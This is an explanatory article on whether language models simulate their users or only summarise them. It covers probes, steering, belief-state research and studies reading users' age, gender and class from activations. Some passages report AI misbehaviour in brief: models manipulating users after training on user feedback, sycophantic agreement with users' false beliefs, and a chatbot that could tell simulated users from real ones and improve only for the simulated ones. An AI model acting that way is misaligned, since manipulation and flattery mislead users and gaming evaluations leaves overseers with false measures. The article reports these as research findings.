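# Do language models simulate their users or only summarise them?

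## What is the difference between simulating a user and summarising one?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and a chatbot is a language model trained to write one side of a conversation. A good reply depends on who the user is. A worried parent asking about a rash needs a different answer from a dermatologist asking the same question. Researchers have found that the numbers a model computes while processing a conversation carry information about the user, such as age, gender and education. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, call this information the "user model".

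The term "user model" can refer to a set of estimates ("adult", "novice", "slightly anxious") that helps the network predict which words come next. It can also refer to something closer to a working model of a person, which the network can run to predict how that person would react to a message before the chatbot sends it. A chatbot that could simulate people's reactions would be better able to manipulate them than one that only estimated their traits, and anyone overseeing it would have to look for different things.

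Computer scientists made a similar distinction before today's chatbots existed. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of programs that must deal with other agents, distinguishes classification from policy reconstruction. Classification predicts properties of another agent, such as its type, while policy reconstruction tries to work out how that agent makes its decisions.

### How a chatbot computes a reply

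The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then reworks the vector at each token separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). Each layer adds its result to the token's vector, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, the open model that Chen and colleagues studied, it holds 5,120 numbers per token. "Activations" are all the numbers that the network computes along the way. The model uses the final vector at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network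 again.

In pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text and adjust its parameters (the billions of stored numbers that determine what it computes) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant by adjusting it further on conversations and on ratings of its answers. The network receives a conversation as one long text, with special markers showing where the system's instructions and each user or assistant turn begin and end. If the software puts the user's marker at the end of the text, the same network will continue writing as the user.

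Researchers in this field often use two tools to look inside a model, probes and steering. A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation vector *x* and predicts some property of the user, typically by computing σ(θ·*x*), where θ is a list of learned weights and σ converts the result to a probability. Steering replaces *x* with *x* + *Nv* while the model is running, where *v* is a direction in activation space and *N* sets the strength of the change, and the researcher then checks whether the output changes. Probing can show that information about the user is present, but it takes something like steering to show that the information affects the output.

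### The two definitions

Write *c* for the conversation so far. A summary is a set of estimates that the network computes from it,

*s* = *f*(*c*),

and that helps it predict what comes next. The set can be long and subtle. It can include what the user believes and wants as well as demographic traits. When the conversation grows, the network applies *f* again and gets new estimates.

A simulation has three parts: a state *z*, which represents the user's current condition; an update rule, *z*′ = *T*(*z*, *a*), which gives the user's condition after reading an assistant message *a*; and an output rule *g*, which turns *z*′ into a likely reply. Because *a* can be any message, including one that nobody has sent, the network can compare *g*(*T*(*z*, *a*₁)) with *g*(*T*(*z*, *a*₂)) to predict which of two drafts would get a better response.

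The definitions have to concern the steps that the network itself carries out, because an engineer could use *f* to build a simulation. They could append an invented message to the conversation, apply *f* to the result, and get estimates of the user's condition after the user reads it. Adding a rule that turns those estimates into replies would make the whole system a simulation.

Engineers who build simulated users on purpose write down much the same structure. *OmniSimulator* (2026), which predicts how people behave on online platforms, rejects a direct mapping from a person's history *H* and present situation *x* to their next action *y*. It puts a hidden state in between:

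*p*(*y* | *H*, *x*) = Σ_z *p*(*y* | *z*, *x*) *p*(*z* | *H*).

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) likewise describes an agent by a starting mental state, a rule for updating it and a rule for choosing actions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) would reserve the term "world model" for systems that keep an internal state, model how it changes and generate testable predictions. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) applies the idea to people with a "mental world model" that can predict how a user will respond emotionally to a particular message. These papers describe what a simulation needs, but they are not evidence that an ordinary chatbot has one.

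Neither definition requires accuracy, so a simulation can be badly wrong about the person and still be a simulation.

### A worked example

Suppose someone writing a pub quiz asks a chatbot for nine more questions in the style of their first, "What is the one man-made structure visible from space?" Their answer is the Great Wall of China. This is a common but false belief, because the wall is very long but only a few metres wide, and the naked eye can't ordinarily pick it out from orbit.

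A summary of this user might record a cheerful adult who is not a specialist in astronomy, wants quiz questions, and believes the Great Wall claim with probability 0.95. That is enough for the network to give a good answer. It can write the questions for a general audience and, because its training has rewarded correcting errors, it can point out that the Great Wall claim is wrong.

A simulation would hold the same estimates as its present state, plus the means to work out what each possible reply would do to them. With invented numbers:

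| Draft reply | User's belief in the claim afterwards | Likely next message |
|---|---|---|
| Nine questions, no comment on the wall | 0.95 | Thanks, and a request for a tiebreaker |
| Nine questions and a flat statement that the claim is a myth | 0.50 | An objection: it was in a schoolbook |
| Nine questions, a sentence on how narrow the wall is, and an offer to make the myth a trick question | 0.10 | A request for the wording |

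The simulation only fills in the table. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* assigns the choice of a row to a separate component, the planner.

Most of what a chatbot does in this situation fits both hypotheses, including using simple vocabulary, politely correcting the user, or giving in and confirming the myth. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models made more factual errors when the researchers added a user's wrong belief to the question, such as by asking for the capital of France and suggesting London. This agreement could come from a forecast that the user will dislike being corrected. It could equally occur without any forecast, if the model's estimate of what the user thinks influences its answer.

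Even answering an objection before the user raises it is weaker evidence of simulation than it looks. Articles that debunk the Great Wall myth often mention that schoolbooks repeat it, and a model can do the same without predicting anything about this particular quizmaster. Training can turn many such reactions into fixed associations, such as avoiding jargon with novices and beginning gently with anxious people.

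A list of stored reactions can imitate a simulation more easily for a single message than for a sequence. Suppose a chatbot can send ten kinds of message. For each type of user, the list needs ten entries to look one turn ahead and a thousand to look three turns ahead, because the reaction to the third message depends on the two before it. An update rule covers all thousand sequences by applying *T* three times. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates the general point with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no answer for 13 × 12. The best behavioural test of the two hypotheses would therefore be whether a model can correctly predict an unusual user's reaction to an unusual series of messages, of a kind unlikely to appear in its training text.

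### Five criteria

Since the quiz answer alone seldom settles anything, it helps to split the question into parts that different experiments can address.

| Criterion | What it asks | Evidence that bears on it | Can a summary meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes beyond surface wording | Do activations reveal more about the user than a simple classifier gets from the words? | Probes, compared with a classifier that works from the text alone | Yes |
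| Is used | Does the answer change when the user model changes? | Steering and other interventions | Yes |
| Separates the user's beliefs from the model's own | Can the network hold "the user thinks so" together with "it is false"? | False-belief questions, and interventions that change one and leave the other alone | Yes, if beliefs are among its estimates |
| Is kept up to date | Does the user model change when the user learns something? | Probes and questions repeated turn by turn | Yes, by estimating afresh |
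| Can be run forward | Does the network predict reactions to messages not yet sent? | Forecasts of dialogue, user turns that the model writes, predicted reactions in the activations | No |

A probe has to beat the accuracy that a simple classifier reaches from the wording alone. Activations are a fixed function of the text, so they cannot contain anything about the user that the text lacks. But the layers can put information that is hard to extract from the text into a form that a small classifier can use. *Conditional probing* (2021) therefore measures what a representation adds to a baseline, which can be nothing. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) looked for signs in the activations that a reasoning model was about to go along with a user's wrong suggestion. Text-only classifiers beat the probes by 8.7% for one of the four models, Falcon-H1R.

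A probe that beats the floor may still not have found the intended property. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that separated true statements from false ones with more than 80% accuracy on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Similarly, a probe meant to detect expertise could be detecting long words instead.

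A network may encode information about a user without using it. Yetman holds that an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, if the system can exploit that information, if doing so supports robust behaviour, and if the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour. A street map of Toronto also carries information about the ink at the printing works, but people don't use that information to find their way. Similarly, a user's spelling may leave a trace of their home country in the activations without affecting the quiz questions. Testing for use means intervening on activations, which requires access to a model's parameters, and outsiders don't have that access for the leading commercial models. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), for instance, reports interventions on open Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters,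 but its evidence on frontier models is limited to their answers.

A box labelled as candy that really contains a pencil shows why beliefs need to be represented separately from the facts. A friend who has seen only the label will guess candy. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) writes this situation as a short program with one variable for what the observer knows and another for what the friend believes, and the program correctly predicts the friend's guess. In a simpler language that can't express the friend's separate belief, the nearest available program gives the friend the observer's knowledge and predicts "pencil". The quizmaster also has a false belief, and will mark a contestant wrong for writing that no such structure is visible. A network with only one slot for the facts about the wall will predict that the quizmaster marks the answer right.

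Users mostly state their beliefs in the first person, which may be harder for models to handle than beliefs attributed to someone else. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) found that models of that year handled false beliefs correctly 80.7% of the time when a third person held them and 54.4% when the speaker did.

Keeping a user model up to date means changing some parts at once while leaving others almost fixed during a conversation. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), a method for training assistants on simulated users, puts values and background in a slow component, while unresolved goals and the history of trust change from turn to turn. If the quizmaster writes "I had no idea", the model should barely change its estimate of their education but discard its estimate of what they believe about the wall.

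A summary gets there by estimating again from the longer conversation. A simulation has already made a prediction and can correct it. In the standard probabilistic form, which *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* gives for agents in general, the new belief about the user's state is

*b*ₜ(*z*′) ∝ *g*(*u*ₜ | *z*′) Σ_z *T*(*z*′ | *z*, *a*ₜ) *b*ₜ₋₁(*z*),

where *T* and *g* now give probabilities. The sum carries the old belief forward through the assistant's message *a*ₜ. The factor in front then favours those states that would have made the user's actual reply *u*ₜ likely.

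### A scale with two ends

In principle, the two hypotheses differ only in whether the user model can be run forward, and even that is a matter of degree. The state of a simulation at any one moment, *z*, is a summary. A summary becomes more like a simulation with each reaction it can predict. A user model might predict only whether the user will be pleased, or look only one reply ahead. The 2017 survey describes type-based reasoning, in which a program keeps a set of alternative decision-making models and works out which best fits the agent it is dealing with. A chatbot that sorted people into "impatient expert" and "nervous beginner", with a few typical reactions attached to each, would fall somewhere between a summary and a simulation. The useful question about a given model is how far ahead it predicts, and in how much detail.

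### Capacity and use

A language model may be able to simulate a person on request without simulating the user it is answering. Researchers in user simulation study the first ability, and *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes the field's goal as an agent that can simulate every action a specific user may take in a specific task. If a researcher asks a model to play a quizmaster, the model has to produce the quizmaster's next message as its output. But if the quizmaster is the user, the model outputs the assistant's reply. Predicting how the user will react is then at most an intermediate step, and the network may have learned to do without it.

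*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration that a model can predict what another player will do without adapting its own behaviour to match. Open models played a hundred rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. When asked to predict the opponent's next move, Llama-2 70B Chat was right 92.1% of the time. But its own play fell short of the best strategy by 0.857 points per round, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Random play falls short by 1.0, and the model would have fallen short by only 0.119 if it had acted on its own predictions. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Riemer and colleagues call the predicting "literal" theory of mind and the adapting "functional" theory of mind.

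Llama-2 is an old model, but the gap also appears in much stronger ones. On the hard tasks in *EnactToM* (2026), seven frontier models correctly answered an average of 45.0% of the questions about what other agents believed. The tasks themselves required acting on such beliefs, and none of the models could reliably complete any of them.

A model can imitate a user convincingly from a summary consisting of a label and a style, so a convincing performance doesn't establish that the model can simulate that user. *COGENT* (2026) points out that a model told to act frustrated will produce text that reports frustration, but nothing connects the report to what the simulated person does next. In a real simulation, experience changes the person's frustration, and that frustration changes how long they persist. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) also reports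 that models in the user's role tend to drift back towards behaving like assistants.

Failing a forecasting test is therefore stronger evidence than passing one. A model that cannot forecast a person's reactions when asked is probably not doing so unasked, although a badly designed test can hide an ability. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models a description of a speaker's state of mind and had them pick out how the dialogue continued. Most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, while Gemini 3 Pro reached about 83%. Unprompted forecasting is therefore much more plausible for Gemini 3 Pro than for the rest, but a high score on request is weak evidence of what happens in an ordinary chat. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) comes a little closer to ordinary conditions by letting the model continue in the user's role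 without instructions to play anyone.

Behavioural evidence is also limited because, as Riemer and colleagues acknowledge, a system can predict another agent perfectly without any explicit model of that agent's mind, for example by relying on a variable that happens to correlate with the agent's reasons. Showing that a chatbot simulates its user while answering would take evidence from inside the computation. A researcher would have to find a predicted reaction in the activations before the reply is complete, check that it differs between possible replies, and then alter it. The chatbot would be using a simulation if increasing the quizmaster's predicted embarrassment made it soften its correction, while its estimates of the quizmaster's expertise and belief about the wall stayed the same. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a predicted reaction could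 appear there. That would also count as simulation if editing the prediction changed the reply.

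## Why would training produce a model of the user at all?

In pretraining, a language model's loss on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, so a higher *p* means a lower loss. The loss has no term for the writer, but text depends on who wrote it. "The best thing for a rash is" continues differently in a dermatology journal than on a forum for new parents. A network that can infer the kind of writer from the earlier text will assign less probability to wrong continuations. According to the argument from prediction, lowering the loss on text by many people therefore tends to produce internal estimates of the person writing.

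A chatbot's user writes only part of the conversation, and is the reader when the network predicts the assistant's reply. People write differently to a child than to a colleague, so inferring who the reader is should also lower the loss, but most of the evidence is about inferring the writer.

### Authors, simulators and mixtures

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested the argument on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believed one set of propositions, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article listed ten propositions that its author believed, without naming the author's type. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward, on 10,000 articles. After five tokens of an article, a linear probe could identify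 the author's type with 98% accuracy. This information also affected the output. When Andreas started the network from its average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

Andreas claims only that language models sometimes form "approximate, partial" representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. A GPT-3 model of the time wrote that its narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that their mother had always made it for them.

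The idea of the language model as a "simulator" comes from a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, which compares the trained network to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to things that move according to those laws. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies this picture to chatbots and describes them as playing a role without ever settling on one character. In a game of twenty questions, for example, the chatbot is supposed to have thought of an object. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the answer, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier replies.

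This is a weaker sense of "simulation" than the one in the first section. For janus, the state of the simulation is the text so far, which advances each time the software adds a token. This description fits any network that writes plausible dialogue, whether or not it works out a user's reaction before replying. Shanahan and colleagues say they take no position on whether the network represents its characters internally.

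*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright et al., 2026) gives the idea the same mathematical form that *OmniSimulator* uses for behaviour on online platforms. A hidden state *z*, here the speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals, links the conversation so far to the next utterance. One factor in the formula gives the probability of each possible speaker, and the other gives the probability of what such a speaker would write. Pretraining pushes the network's predictions towards the average over all possible speakers. A network could get that average right without computing the two factors separately, so the formula alone doesn't show that the network contains a model of the speaker.

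*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. It treats the claim that pretraining teaches models to simulate personas as a hypothesis.

There is some evidence that models estimate *z*. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gave an instruction-tuned model a growing list of first-person statements by one persona. The paper described the model's internal state as a weighted mixture of several personas, and the weight on the correct one rose to 0.96. But this was the persona the model was speaking as, not a user it was answering.

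### What one word reveals

Suppose that 20% of the people who ask a chatbot about rashes are doctors and 80% are parents. The word "erythema", a medical term for redness, appears in 40% of the doctors' messages and 2.5% of the parents'. After seeing the word, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(doctor | "erythema") = (0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.025) = 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8.

Suppose also that 30% of doctors mention a biopsy in their next message, compared with 5% of parents. The best prediction is 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 10% without the clue and 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 25% with it. This improvement lowers the average loss by about 0.09 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.

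If the user's type is the only thing connecting the two messages, the number 0.8 is a sufficient statistic, so *p*(future | past) = *p*(future | statistic), and the network could discard the first message and predict just as well. Real people come in more than two types, and their state changes during a conversation. A sufficient statistic for a real user would therefore be a distribution over many states that needs updating with every message.

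### Beliefs over hidden states

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks learn such distributions. It used hidden Markov models, simple machines with a few internal states. At each step the machine emits a token and either changes state or stays put, with fixed probabilities. An observer sees only the tokens, and its belief is a list of probabilities η, one for each state. Let *M*ₓ be the table of probabilities of emitting token *x* while moving from each state to each state, including itself. After seeing *x*, the correct new belief is η*M*ₓ divided by the sum of its entries. This is a version of the belief update in the first section, and the doctor example is the special case in which the state never changes.

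Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the tokens and used linear regression to look for η in the residual stream. For one three-state machine, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. The same fractal appeared on a plane in the network's 64-dimensional residual stream. It collapsed when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which text, so the regression alone did not produce it.

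In a second machine, many different beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next token, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched the distances between beliefs (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and poorly matched the distances between next-token predictions (*R*² = 0.31). Two histories that lead to the same prediction now may lead to different ones later, and a network that merged them would have higher loss on those later predictions.

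Shai and colleagues suggest that users fit the same framework. The network has to infer what kind of user wrote the text and what state that user is in. But their machines had only three to five states, and they did not test whether the network carries out the update rule.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found similar representations in ordinary language models. They gave six open models, from Gemma-4-E2B to Qwen3.5-9B, long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with peak *R*² values between 0.83 and 0.99, and replacing the belief inside a model moved its predictions towards those the new belief implied. The language models learned these unfamiliar processes from the prompt alone. However, their predictions settled only after 5,000 to 10,000 letters, far more evidence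 than most users provide about themselves.

### Would a perfect summary contain a simulation?

A perfect predictor of chat transcripts would have to predict the user's turns as well as the assistant's. It would therefore have to preserve every difference between users that could affect later turns, such as how the quizmaster who believes in the Great Wall myth would react to being corrected. So an optimal summary would contain at least a probability distribution over *z*, the state of a simulation.

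It would also come close to containing the rest. In a hidden Markov model, the probability of a whole series of future tokens is

η*M*₁*M*₂…*M*ₙ**1**,

where *M*₁ is the table for the first future token, *M*₂ the table for the second, and so on, and **1** is a column of ones that adds up the result. Anyone who has the belief and the tables can run the process forward through any series of tokens, including an assistant message that nobody has sent. But predicting one token at a time only requires updating on tokens that have already arrived. Low loss can therefore explain why a network would hold the ingredients of a simulation without showing that it ever runs one.

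Pretraining could reward a network for simulating how a reader will react. A person who softens a correction has often imagined how the reader will take it, so simulating that reaction could help the network predict the person's words. A learned association between beginners and gentle corrections would also help, and it needs less computation.

Real networks are also far from this ideal. The mathematical result that Shai and colleagues rely on applies to recurrent networks, which have to carry everything forward in memory. A transformer can use attention to look back at earlier text, so Shai and colleagues treat the extension to transformers as a hypothesis. They also point out that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. The network would have to compress it and lose some information.

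### The case for cheap cues

The opposing argument is that a network with limited capacity will keep whatever lowers the loss most, which may include very little about the user. In the rash example, a direct link from "erythema" to "biopsy" gives the same 25% as inferring that the user is probably a doctor. An estimate of the user becomes useful when there are many cues and many consequences. Linking 1,000 cues directly to 1,000 consequences takes a million connections, while routing them all through "doctor" takes 2,000. This favours a summary over many separate word associations. It does not similarly favour a simulation over a summary, as long as a few traits account for most of what is predictable.

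The experiments on belief states partly support this view. Balcells and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a rule based only on the last three to five letters, but its activations contained better information than it used in its final predictions.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) steered one language model among eight hidden states while it wrote ordinary prose, then trained a second model, with 110 million parameters, on that text. A probe on the second model identified the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the first model. Knowing the hidden state improved prediction by only 0.05 to 0.1 nats per token, and Jerpelea suggests that it shaped little of the network's internal geometry because ordinary features of language took up most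 of the capacity. Knowing a user's mood may improve prediction even less on a typical token, although a larger model has more spare capacity.

Evidence from natural text is even weaker. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that behave like a belief over several states. Five of 13 candidates passed at least one version of the main test. The best-supported candidate seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person, and others tracked properties like formality and sentence complexity. These properties of the text give only a little information about its writer.

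### When it pays to model a partner

Prediction is only one reason to model someone. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained small recurrent networks to play Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two cooks make and serve soup. Partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served. The network earned reward only for soup, not for learning about its partner, but it could decide which job the partner did.

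Linear probes could read the partner's speeds from the network's memory, and did so more accurately as the game went on. When the researchers swapped in a partner with the opposite strengths halfway through, the network reassigned the jobs. Networks trained with the same variety of partners but unable to assign jobs encoded much less about their partners, even less than networks trained with only one partner. They still encoded some information, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result.

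In pretraining, a language model is like the networks without influence, because its predictions never change the text it is predicting. It gains influence when developers train it on the consequences of its own replies. The comparison is loose, since the networks played only one game and had a memory of only 128 numbers. They also learned a summary. Mon-Williams and colleagues probed for two speeds and did not test whether the networks predicted a partner's reaction to an instruction before giving it.

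### What post-training changes

Post-training usually begins with example conversations, and developers often compute the loss only on the assistant's turns. The user's messages still pass through the network, and errors in predicting the assistant's reply still change how the network processes them, so estimating the user still helps reduce the loss. Predicting what the user will write next does not, so this stage trains *f*, the rule that produces a summary, but not *g*, the rule that turns a user's state into the user's next message.

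Post-training may then weaken the model's ability to write as a user. Kang and colleagues compared open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters before and after post-training. On a measure of similarity to human text that runs from 0 to 1, the pretrained versions scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three collections of conversations, and the post-trained versions scored substantially lower. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the post-trained models were told to simulate a user while the pretrained ones just continued the dialogue. Kang and colleagues attribute the drop to post-training giving the model one consistent voice. On one view, post-training selects that voice from the personas the model learned in pretraining.

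Next, human raters compare replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely, which rewards predicting what raters like. A fixed habit, such as sounding confident, would be enough if all raters liked the same things, but if their tastes differ, it helps to estimate which kind of person is asking. The rater is often a paid annotator, or a second model trained to imitate annotators, so the network may learn more about annotators than about the person in the chat. Training on users' own feedback ties the reward to that person, and in experiments it has led models to manipulate users.

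Even then, the network can store what raters liked as fixed associations, without forecasting anyone's reaction as it writes. Forecasting becomes more useful when the reward depends on a long conversation with someone no stored rule fits. Some developers now train chatbots in conversations with simulated users, which is a step toward that kind of reward. Kang and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained this way could learn to tell simulated users from real ones and improve only for the simulated ones. It would need only a one-bit summary of the user to do this, recording whether the user is simulated or real.

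## Can a user's traits be read from a model's activations?

If training pushes a network to estimate who is writing, researchers should be able to find those estimates in a chatbot. In 2024 Chen and colleagues looked in Llama-2-Chat-13B for estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A summary of the user could include all of these traits, so finding them wouldn't show that the model can simulate what the user would do next. But a model that lacked even these estimates would be unlikely to simulate its users.

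### From role-played users to a dashboard

Training a probe requires conversations in which the user's traits are known, but chat logs rarely include age or income. Chen and colleagues therefore had two chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself, write conversations featuring a user with a given trait. They released roughly 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per trait. Age had four classes (from child to older adult), education and socioeconomic status had three each, and gender had two. They also tried a non-binary gender class but dropped it, partly because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

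They ran the conversations through Llama-2-Chat and trained two sets of linear probes to predict the trait from the residual stream at the last token. For the "reading" probes, they first added text asking the model about the user, and these probes identified the trait in 94 to 98% of held-out conversations. The "control" probes used the end of the user's own message, just before the model would normally start its reply, and were right 91 to 96% of the time.

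The control probes' scores are the better guide to ordinary chats. A question about the user's age makes the age relevant to predicting the next word, so a reading probe may detect an inference that the network would not otherwise have made.

Chen and colleagues also used the control probes' directions for steering. When they pushed the activations towards a lower socioeconomic status, for example, the model could leave the more expensive flights out of its travel advice. They built both tools into a dashboard beside the chat window, which showed the model's estimate of each trait and let people change it. In a study with 19 participants, people liked seeing the estimates, felt more in control, and used the dashboard to uncover biased answers. The study is good evidence that such a display is useful, but it doesn't establish how much the model inferred about the participants beyond what was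 obvious from their messages.

In *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues extended the work to several open models. They used causal mediation analysis, which breaks the path from a cause to its effect into steps and tests each one. They first changed the user's traits in the conversation and used probes to check that the activations changed too. Then they kept the text the same, changed the activations along the probe's direction, and checked that the output changed. Across 120 requests, steering the activations this way had the same effects as telling the model about the user in the prompt. Gradually raising the model's estimate of the user's socioeconomic status gradually raised the prices of the items it suggested.

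Both steps can succeed even if the user's words affect the reply mostly by routes other than the trait estimate. A mention of a "starter home" could lead directly to suggestions of cheap furniture, with the estimate of the user's wealth adding very little. To measure how much the estimate contributes, researchers would have to hold it fixed while changing the words, and see how much of the difference between the replies remained.

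In the 2025 work, Chen and colleagues also tested the probes trained on role-played conversations on real people. They used them, without retraining, to predict the gender of Reddit users from their comments. The predictions matched the users' self-reported gender 89.5% of the time, so the probes must have learned more than how chatbots imitate men and women. But Reddit comments contain plenty of verbal cues, and Chen and colleagues don't report how well a simple text classifier does on the same comments.

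Models can also infer traits from real writing when asked directly. GPT-3.5-turbo was 86% accurate on gender when given about 300 words from essays on the dating site OKCupid. Its predictions of age and sexuality were no better than guesses based on how common each group was on the site.

### Which cues move the estimates?

People seldom state their traits to a chatbot, so a useful user model would have to infer them from indirect cues. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, tested this in four open models: Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2 1B. They trained probes on 2,500 synthetic messages in which users stated their gender, race and class. The messages also mentioned people with different traits, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so that the probes couldn't rely on the word "rich"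 alone. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then applied the probes to messages that gave only a name, a job or an interest.

In Magistral, the probe for gender scored 0.989 on first names, which means that, given a random message with a typically male name and another with a typically female name, it ranks the two correctly 98.9% of the time. The probe for race scored 0.984 on surnames that are common among Black or White Americans. In Qwen3, the gender readings for 50 occupations closely followed the share of women working in them in the United States, with a rank correlation of 0.866. Readings of social class followed wages less closely, with correlations from 0.396 in Qwen3 to 0.701 in GPT-OSS.

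A text classifier trained on the same 2,500 messages would probably fail here, because a message like "I'm a woman" doesn't show whether Connor is a man's name. The probes relied on associations that the models had learned in pretraining. OLMo's training data is public, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the gender read from its activations for different occupations correlated at 0.795 with the gender of the people doing those jobs in a sample of that data.

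A network could associate "nurse" with "female" without estimating anything about the user. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked that their probes could tell a poor user from a rich neighbour when the message described both people. But their tests of names and jobs used first-person messages, so those tests don't show whether the probes detected that the user is a nurse or only that the text mentions one.

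Indirect cues also affected the answers of GPT-5, a leading commercial model at the time. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked it to choose between two jobs for a user whose favourite sport was listed in the chatbot's stored memory. It picked the stereotypically male job in 82.7% of cases when the sport was associated with men, and in 62.5% when it was associated with women. But it refused more than 98% of requests for the same advice "as a man" or "as a woman". These results show that the sport affected the choice, but not that the model estimated the user's gender to make it.

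*What gives you away* (2026) tested how individual cues change probe readings in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It compared 520 pairs of messages, each made by changing a single feature in one of 48 neutral messages on everyday topics. Adding an emoji moved the gender reading by an average of 0.62 logits, compared with 0.035 for a random edit. (A probability *p* corresponds to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) logits, so 0 logits is a probability of one half.) A single emoji flipped the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female.

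More complex grammar raised the estimate of the user's education, while typos and missing punctuation tended to lower it. Words suggesting luxury, such as "five-star", changed the predicted socioeconomic class in 6 of 10 pairs, but words suggesting a small budget did so in only 1 of 16. Switching between American and British spelling had almost no effect on the estimate of any trait.

The probe gave a neutral message a 0.94 probability of coming from a male user, or about 2.75 logits. Adding "As a dad of three" raised the logit by another 2.75, to a probability of 0.996. "As a mum of three" lowered it by the same amount, but because the probe started so far towards "male", this only brought the probability down to 0.50. Some of this default may come from the probe rather than the model. When asked directly for the user's gender after a neutral message, the model answered "male" 78% of the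 time, while the probe classified the user as male 85% of the time.

The probe also seems to have partly measured the gender of other people in the message. "My husband and I" came out as slightly more male than "My wife and I", although "I have a husband" came out as female. Mentioning a brother or a sister shifted the reading towards that relative's gender. With probes retrained on three other models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the same cues moved the same traits by roughly similar relative amounts, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. It is unclear whether probes on much larger models would also mix the user's gender with that of relatives.

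Stereotypes can even outweigh what users say about themselves. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández gave models synthetic conversations containing stereotypical cues. For a number of groups, the models' inferences persisted after the user explicitly identified with a different group. A well-calibrated summary would give far more weight to the explicit statement. The choice of cue also matters. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six ways of conveying the same trait to seven models. They criticise earlier studies for relying on a single cue, such as a name, because models are sensitive to how a prompt is worded. The emoji result is therefore mainly evidence about emoji, and it is evidence about gender only to the extent that other cues give the same result.

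### How much does the wording explain?

All of these cues are in the text, so a classifier that doesn't use a language model could use many of them too. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well such a classifier does on the conversations that Chen and colleagues released in 2024. Garg reduced each conversation to weighted counts of its words, pairs of neighbouring words, and strings of two to four characters, then trained a linear classifier to predict each trait from those counts. It was right 92 to 98% of the time, about as often as the published probes.

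Garg's point is that a probe score means little without two reference points. The floor is the score that one can reach from a restricted description of the input, in this case the counts. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score *U* is the share of it that the probe recovers:

*U* = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

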